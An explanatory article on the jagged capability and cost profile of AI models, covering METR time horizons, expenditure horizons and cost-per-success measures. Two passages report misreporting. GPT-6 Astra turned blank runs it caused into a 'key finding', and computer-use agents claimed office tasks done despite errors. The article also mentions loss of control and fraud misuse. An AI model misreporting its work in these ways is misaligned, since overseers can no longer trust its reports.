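# Uneven AI efficiency across tasks and what it means for deployment risk

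## Capability, efficiency and the uneven profile of AI models

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some kinds of work far better and more cheaply than people but fail at other work that looks no harder. This pattern is called a jagged profile. It determines which jobs businesses can hand over to the models and which harmful activities become cheap.

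Two chart-making jobs show the pattern on a small scale. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could take over its own staff's work. One job was to make a basic chart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gets this right on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives Fable 5.1's price as $50 per million tokens written (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), so a reply of 10,000 tokens would cost 50 cents. The other job was to design a graphic in Epoch's house style, with many earlier examples to work from. Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information for the graphic to communicate well, while Epoch's designer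 produced a clean, simple chart. An outsider would expect the two jobs to take a designer about the same time, since both end in a single chart.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, and on average their work met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. But Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met the easier points, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of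 these newer models met the employee standard.

### Capability and efficiency

Capability is whether a model can do a task at all, and efficiency is how much the result costs when it can. Fable 5.1 can make a basic chart, and does so efficiently. It can't make the house-style graphic, so its low price per token doesn't matter for that task.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically. The paper examines whether AI research done by AI could keep speeding itself up without more chips or people. It places the tasks of AI research on a scale from 0 to 1. Models can do every task up to a point α, which represents capability, and each unit of compute spent on one of those tasks yields ν units of output, where ν represents efficiency. Past α, only human work produces output. Compute here means inference compute, which is used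 to run a finished model, rather than the training compute used to make it.

The usual economic model of research leaves out α, the share of tasks that are automated. It assumes that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes instead that the tasks depend on one another, so the ones still left to people hold back the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity then cannot exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what human researchers manage alone, where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At the paper's σ of 0.61, this ceiling is about six times the human level when half the tasks are automated and about 370 times when nine tenths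 are. Greater capability also has a limited effect on its own, because a fixed stock of compute then has to cover more tasks, leaving less for each.

Efficiency can improve without any gain in capability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Because the comparison holds performance fixed, it does not measure gains in capability.

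A capable model can also be too expensive for most work. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with a 20% cut in its price per token, and it took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. It wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54, according to figures relayed in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper result if the model writes many more tokens. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and argues that many tasks already cannot justify its cost.

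Some releases improve capability and efficiency together, and the clearest cases involve agents. An agent is a model that acts through software over many steps, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, or installing and testing a program. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

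A larger budget may not help an agent that lacks the capability for a task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two agents through long research projects, and both finished having spent less than half of their budget for model use. One tried and ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then never revised its approach again, although it had 110 hours left before its original deadline.

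Even so, the limits of what models can do are shifting quickly. Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The best models had trouble winning it at all, but six months later they won more than nine in ten games on its basic difficulty setting.

Judging whether a model is capable or cheap requires a human baseline, which shows how well people do the same task and, ideally, what they cost. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, priced its human experts at $119 an hour and compared this with the models' fees plus the rent of the chips they used. On the four tasks where it plotted score against total spending, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the people for less money. The people's results varied widely, though, and a baseline's reliability also depends on the conditions under which people were tested. *Faster AI, Uneven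 Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) discusses a study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of a set of difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the study barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues.

### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a field experiment with management consultants that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023. According to Gans (2026) in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularised the related term "jagged intelligence". Toner explains the usual diagram of the idea in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. A smooth dashed line runs through tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The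 frontier of what AI can do zigzags across that line, so some of these tasks fall well inside the frontier and others outside.

The gaps are different from those in 2023. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) estimates that the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model caught none of these problems unprompted, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick had pointed it out.

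METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap is wider still in physical work, where robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 AI Index figure cited by Margondai and colleagues.

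The profile also varies between models. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models how a jagged frontier affects users who cannot see it. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer only at scattered points and interpolates between them. The true answers wander at random between known points, so for a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This error is zero at a and b and largest midway between them. The AI is therefore competent near the known points and unreliable in the middle of long gaps, but the user sees only an overall score.

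Gans uses the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer would report an average span of 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is too dangerous, the walker is right to stay off the bridge, even though its reported average looks fine. Doubling the number of pylons makes the bridge safer by cutting the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. The effect is stronger when the known points, represented by the pylons, fall at random, and the gap around a typical task is then on average twice as long as the average gap. A walker who could see the pylons would use only the short spans, and so would get some value even from a bridge that is too dangerous to cross without seeing them.

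This is a deliberate simplification to keep the algebra tractable. It explains how AI can perform well on average but unexpectedly badly on some tasks, but it doesn't identify which real tasks those are.

Measured averages can mislead in a related way. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether people can trust agents to spend money, found that Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of what it spent on payments and 39.2% of what it spent on research. Opus 5.5 wasted more on both, at 3.6% and 48.8%. Yet Opus 5.5 wasted less of its total spending, 20.2% against 24.4%, because Fable 5.2 spent a larger share of its money on research, where both models had their highest rates of waste.

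### Errors where models are weak, misuse where they are strong

A model's uneven profile makes deployment risky in two ways. People may rely on the model for tasks it does badly and get errors. The model may also be good at something harmful. Somebody could then misuse it, or it could act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop, which researchers call loss of control.

Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, argue that better models will reduce risks from incompetence, while risks from malicious people will persist or grow. They had six models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations for the risk that AI assistance adds, and human experts checked a subset. Misuse was a concern in 12.2% of the low-risk tasks and in all 74 of the high-risk ones. These ratings are mostly models' opinions about experts using AI at work,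 not records of harm, so they are better evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of risk than for the percentages.

Gans's formula may explain why the two risks behave so differently. A user who relies on the AI gains 1 − e/q, where e is the expected squared error and q is large when the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. A hospital has a small q, so one gap in the model's abilities can rule the tool out. Gans has ordinary users in mind, but the formula also fits a fraudster. Someone sending thousands of fake messages loses almost nothing when one fails, so q is large. The gaps hardly matter to the fraudster, who cares about how cheaply the model does the tasks it can do.

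That cost varies enormously between activities. Toner observes that some AI abilities are easy to scale up 100,000-fold while others take a lot of effort even at 1x, and recommends paying attention to the order in which abilities arrive and how intensely people can exploit them. The rest of this discussion covers misuse and loss of control, starting with which harmful uses reach scale first. Evaluators commonly rate a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it, so the second question is whether that measure puts the harmful uses in the right order.

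## Measuring what AI costs relative to a person

More money buys better results from both a person and an AI agent, but at different rates, so which of them is cheaper depends on the budget. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are out of date, but they still show why a score at a single budget is a poor basis for comparing costs.

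### Two score curves

A score curve shows performance on a task as a function of the money, time or tokens spent on it. In *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR builds a family of measures from two such curves. s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x) is the score a person reaches for the same x. Inverting a curve gives the least spending needed to reach a score of s, which for a person is s_H⁻¹(s). Here x is money, so that wages and model fees share one scale. It should include everything the work consumes, such as the computing time for experiments.

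To illustrate the measures, suppose the task is to speed up a slow program, and the score is the percentage increase in its speed. A person costs $100 for each 1%, so spending x dollars on a person gives a score of s_H(x) = x/100. The agent gains much more per dollar at first, but each additional dollar adds less, following s_A(x) = √x. For $100, the agent delivers a 10% gain and the person 1%.

| Speed gain | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Efficiency ratio | Saved by using the agent |
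|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | 10 | $900 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 | 2 | $2,500 |
| 80% | $8,000 | $6,400 | 1.25 | $1,600 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $0 |
| 120% | $12,000 | $14,400 | 0.83 | −$2,400 |

The efficiency ratio is the cost for a person to reach a given result divided by the cost for an AI to reach the same result, or s_H⁻¹(s)/s_A⁻¹(s). In the example, this is 100s/s² = 100/s, so the agent costs a tenth as much as the person for a 10% gain but half as much for a 50% gain.

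The expenditure horizon is the budget above which a person achieves more than an AI given the same money. Formally, it is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are what the AI and the person achieve with x dollars. For example, if s_A(x) = √x and s_H(x) = x/100, the horizon is $10,000.

The cost saving is the most a buyer can save by using the agent before switching to a person. It is the maximum of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x, which here is 100√x − x. The maximum falls at x = $2,500, where one more dollar buys the same improvement from the agent as from the person. At that point the agent has delivered a 50% gain that would have cost $5,000 in wages, so the saving is $2,500. A buyer who wants a 100% gain can spend $2,500 on the agent and then $5,000 on a person, or $7,500 in total instead of $10,000. This assumes the person can pick up where the agent stopped and continue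 at the usual rate.

Each measure fails in some circumstances. Suppose a better agent charges a steady $50 for each 1%. It beats the person at every budget, so there is no finite expenditure horizon, and the cost saving grows without limit. The efficiency ratio still works and equals 2 at every score. But the ratio is uninformative when the agent cannot reach the chosen score, because the agent's cost is then infinite and the ratio is zero however low its fees. The ratio also changes with the score unless the two cost curves differ only by a constant factor.

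The expenditure horizon becomes unstable when the two curves run close together, because a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. It can also be a poor measure of an agent's value. If the agent in the example could never get past a 30% gain, its horizon would fall 70%, from $10,000 to $3,000, but the cost saving would fall only from $2,500 to $2,100, because most of the saving comes from the early, cheap gains.

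The curves are harder to draw than to define because the score halfway through a long run can differ from the score of a run half as long. Someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day, and an agent may too. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored.

### Cost per success

Many tasks are scored only as success or failure. For these tasks, the cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in ten, a buyer needs ten attempts on average and pays $20.

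Erol, El and colleagues (2025) developed this measure for language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. They write it as C/R, where C is the expected cost of an attempt and R is the probability of a correct answer, so it is infinite when R is zero. They then add human experts, whom they assume to be right nearly every time, and take the cheapest option for each problem. Among the models they tested, all now obsolete, the best option changed with the kind of problem. With an expert available as a fallback, two-digit addition cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, though both cost under two cents. The order reversed on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, where the expected cost was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small model.

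Spending more on each attempt lowers the cost per success only if it raises the probability of success by a larger proportion than the cost. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tested this in competitive programming. Several independent tries gave better accuracy for the money than one long agent run, and capping the spending on each attempt was more economical than leaving it unlimited. The agents wasted money on repetition and poor debugging.

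The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Real tasks often violate these assumptions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would therefore have helped only on the tasks with mixed results, even though an average success rate of 50% would suggest that two attempts are usually enough.

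The cost of using a model also includes checking whether its work is good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on professional work, gives a naive cost ratio of H/M, where H is the human's cost and M is the model's. A fuller version is H/(M + R + (1 − w)H), where R is now the cost of an expert's review and w is the share of cases in which the model's work beats the human's. The buyer pays for the model and the review, then pays a person to do the task whenever the model's work falls short. Reviews took 109 minutes on average and cost $86.

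If a task costs $400 in wages and a model costs $4 and wins half the time, the naive ratio of human to AI cost is 100. Adding $86 for review and an expected $200 for a person to redo the tasks the model loses lowers the ratio to 400/(4 + 86 + 200), or about 1.4. Even if the model won every time, the ratio would be only 4.4. A cheaper model would hardly change this, because review accounts for $86 of the remaining $90.

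### The NanoGPT study

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, July 2026) estimates both curves for a real research problem taken from the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public project, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

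For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took about 142 hours and produced speedups adding up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had the model Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six interview records, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

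The six records behind that average ranged from about 4 to about 53 hours per 1% gain. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. The estimate also omits around 500 hours that one contributor mentioned spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas. Still, the average time per 1% gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which is why METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

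For the agent curve, METR let six models work alone on improving the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including model fees and rental of up to 32 chips. Because training times are noisy, METR afterwards re-ran every solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times.

The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished in these re-runs, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. These amounts are small compared with the human labour in the whole project, which METR puts at about $250,000. The project's maintainer judged roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's worth merging, and praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader.

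If an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not necessarily double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once one run has found them, the next has little left to find, while people can go on to other kinds. This also means that an agent's measured horizon will be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on. At least one of the records before the starting point came from AI.

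The dollar figures depend heavily on the human estimate. If a 1% gain costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400. That is more than any run was allowed to spend, so the figure presumably relies on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing further. GPT-5.5's horizon ranges from $160 to $9,400 under the same two estimates. The study supports the claim that agents' returns flatten early on this problem more strongly than it supports any particular horizon.

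METR's setup was probably also wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would shift the agents' curves to the left, but METR doubts that this would change the horizons much, because the curves are already nearly flat where they meet the human line. The study leaves out people working with AI, who might do better than people or AI alone. It is also quickly becoming outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* notes that it omits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Those models have since had successors.

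### The dispute over hourly costs

The NanoGPT study covers one problem, while METR's time-horizon data cover over a hundred software tasks. Researchers disagree on what the METR data show about cost. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI by dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. He compared the result with a human wage of $120 an hour. His data came from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with the money spent per task. At its most economical point, each model was far cheaper than a person, with rates from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Rates rose steeply near the models' limits. Grok 4's rate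 rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour, and GPT-5's rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continued, new models would reach each horizon at an impractical price, and real use would fall further behind METR's headline trend. Ord called the evidence moderate and warned that the OpenAI prices, which METR had estimated from those of o1, could be several times too high.

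Two posts on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reach the opposite conclusion. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that AI runs may cost more because the tasks are larger. A job that takes a person twice as long also costs twice as much in wages, so the relevant measure is AI cost as a share of human cost. The other post, from 2026, calculates that share from METR's data. For tasks that each model completed near its 50% horizon, it divides the cost of the run by the cost of a person. The share was roughly 3% for frontier models, with no upward trend across generations. Capping AI spending at a quarter or even a thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the growth of the horizon, which still doubled about every three months.

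The two sides disagree mainly because they divide different costs by the length of the task. Ord used the per-task spending cap a model needs to reach its horizon. That horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, including ones much longer than the horizon. A few expensive successes on tasks of four hours or more raise the curve, so the cap has to be high enough to cover them. Ord's method therefore divides the cost of a very long task by the length of a shorter one.

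GPT-5 shows how large the effect is. Ord's rate of $120 an hour implies about $240 for a two-hour task. Using better price data, the second Redwood post finds that Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours. The median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29.

For the cost of the work itself, the Redwood figure is the better guide. Ord's figure is closer to the cap an evaluator would have to set to reproduce a headline horizon. But 3% underestimates the cost per success because it leaves out failed attempts, which can be expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, found that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. If failures near the horizon were that much more expensive than successes, and half of all attempts failed, the 3% would become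 about 23%. This is only a rough check because it mixes two sets of tasks, but the AI would still cost less than a quarter of what a person does.

### Cheap or impossible

These low figures fit the broader argument in *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) that when agents can do a task, they can generally do it more cheaply than people.

Cost per success may explain why the middle would be so thin. If an attempt costs 3% of what a person costs, retrying until the agent succeeds costs more than the person only when the chance of success is below 3%. At a 10% chance, the agent costs 30% as much as the person. So if attempts are independent and failures are easy to spot, the agent is uneconomic only on tasks it almost always fails. The middle gets wider when an expert has to check each attempt. In the GDPval example, the model's fee and the review cost $90 per attempt, compared with $400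 for a person to do the task, so retrying costs more than the person whenever the chance of success is below 22.5%.

Some of the best evidence that AI costs less than a person comes from very long tasks, where a high price would be least surprising. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At Ord's $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost between $9,600 and $81,600, an efficiency ratio of roughly 40 to 325. Models may have seen some of these programs in training, which would make the results look better than they should. Mantell and Stewart report that even one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost only $2,600 for a single 19-day run, which would pay an engineer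 for less than three days. Opus 4.7 led the test at the time with 56% of tasks solved, so failure was a much bigger obstacle than price.

Spending in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* also supports the claim. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved, and that share should have been far lower if more money reliably turned failures into successes. However, many of the unsolved runs were still making progress after hours of work, so the models might have solved some of these tasks with a larger budget.

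The strictest version of the claim is false. In the NanoGPT study, Opus 4.8 matched or beat the human rate up to a speedup of about 1.3%, then reached nearly 1.5% at a higher cost than a person would have charged. Those last gains were small, which is consistent with a thin middle. o3 at $350 an hour would be a more serious counterexample, but that figure relies on an estimated price and an inflated budget, as described above.

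Cunningham offers little evidence in this short, unfinished note and favours a weaker version of the claim that is easier to test. In this version, agents' returns have a lower elasticity than people's at every level of spending. Elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. A firm that gets value V from spending E does best when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of value. At that point, the elasticity equals E/V, which is spending as a share of value.

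The speedup example gives the same result. If each 1% of speed is worth $100, the firm should spend $2,500 on the agent and get $5,000 of value, so E/V is one half, which is also the elasticity of a square root. The person's elasticity is 1, and $5,000 of value costs $5,000. The lower the elasticity, the less a firm spends for each dollar of value, so agents could be doing a lot of valuable work while using a small part of the budget. Spending on AI would then be a poor indicator of how much work it does, for criminals as well as companies.

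If the claim is even roughly right, the efficiency ratio is far above 1 on the tasks a model can do and zero on the others, with few tasks near 1. Falling prices would then widen the model's lead on the tasks it can already do but bring few new ones within reach. Most new tasks would come from gains in capability. A study of token budgets cited by METR is consistent with this. It found that newer models gained more from being able to do additional tasks, and do them reliably, than from greater efficiency.

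A harmful task would then tend to become cheap at about the time it becomes possible, without an earlier period of high prices to serve as a warning. Knowing how long the task takes a person would not be enough to predict when that happens, because the tasks GPT-5 always completed took human experts about as long as the tasks it always failed.

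## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators rate many tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, a practice called the human-time anchor. Scores on ordinary benchmarks have no common unit, and new models soon reach the top of each one. Human working time, by contrast, is a common unit that runs from seconds to months, so one scale can cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2026.

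### Building a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon with 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up software that tests trading strategies, one of the longer tasks, takes eight hours.

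METR timed skilled people on most of these tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean does. Researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

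The last step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and b are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each time t doubles, the odds of failure rise by a factor of e^b.

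Suppose a model has a 50% horizon h of 100 minutes and a slope b of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives a gap of 2.3 doublings between t and h, or a factor of about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 20 minutes.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
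|---|---|
| 12.5 minutes | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 35% |
| 500 minutes | 20% |
| 800 minutes | 14% |

A slope of 0.6 is close to the average on METR's tasks. (In METR's own formula, which uses natural logarithms, the same slope is 0.87.) The gap in the example is also typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length.

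A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By early 2026 it had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Whether human time predicts difficulty for a model

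A time horizon can rank tasks only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. The slope b measures how far this is true. If b were zero, the model would be equally likely to complete a three-second task and an eight-hour one, and it would have no horizon. If b were 0.25, a model with a 100-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of only two minutes and a 30% chance of completing a 1,000-minute task.

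On METR's own tasks, human working time predicts difficulty for AI models well on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates across all the models they tested. One explanation is that longer tasks contain more steps at which a model can fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

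Ord points out that this mechanism implies a slightly different curve, under which a 100-minute horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of 32 minutes at 80%, instead of 20. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) built a step-based model that reproduces correlations between AI models that METR's curve misses, though it does not yet explain the pattern across tasks.

Outside software, the evidence is more mixed. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Science questions, competition mathematics and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Computer use, in which a model operates programs and websites much as a person does, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Doubling times ranged from about 3 months on practice papers for a mathematics competition to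 about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

Human working time can be a poor way to compare the difficulty of different kinds of tasks, as the gap in computer use shows. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software completes 74% of software tasks that take a person half an hour. If its horizon in computer use is two minutes, it completes 9% of computer-use tasks that take a person equally long.

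These figures are approximate. For OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, METR had overall scores instead of results for each task, so it had to assume a slope of 0.6. It took the human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. It would not be surprising if the size of the gap were off by a factor of two or three, but only a much larger error would eliminate the gap.

METR also found activities, such as answering questions about videos, in which the obvious measure of length barely predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps, because the question still concerns only a few moments in it. People can also skip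 through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they would need.

The results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, are more troubling. A job's price had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though pay should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours and the work resembles the tasks where METR's method works well. METR has no explanation for this result.

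Human working time can also become a weaker predictor of difficulty as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo, but only weakly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that can answer nearly every question won't necessarily make its few errors on the ones that take people longest.

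### Computer use in 2026

The 2025 gap has closed on short computer tasks. People completed 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most errors came from misreading the screen, and the models usually still reported the work as done.

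Working through a screen still costs models more than working through code. When Artificial Analysis gave the top models code tools for the same office tasks, they scored about two points higher at a third to half of the cost. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the finished result. Claude Opus 5 met 75.7% of these goals, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The models' mistakes still included misplaced clicks.

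Long workflows remain harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced short exercises with complete jobs in which an agent has to carry information between applications. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). On Steel's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% when only fully completed jobs count. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

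If every job took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, completing 41.7% of them would imply a 50% horizon of about 65 minutes. The horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025, so by this estimate it has doubled roughly five times in a year and a half. This rough calculation agrees with METR's finding that computer use lagged behind software but improved at a similar rate. Computer use still lags, since Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in software is about 11 times the 65-minute estimate.

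### How the token budget changes the horizon

A measured horizon also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with METR's software tasks and its own hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time the task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it.

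The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time t a person takes, following a power law, t^k. AISI's fitted values of k range from roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and the comparison can include only those that at least one agent solved.

AISI illustrates the trend with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These are at best a loose guide, because they rise too fast to match the exponent k. Even with k equal to 1, a one-hour task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

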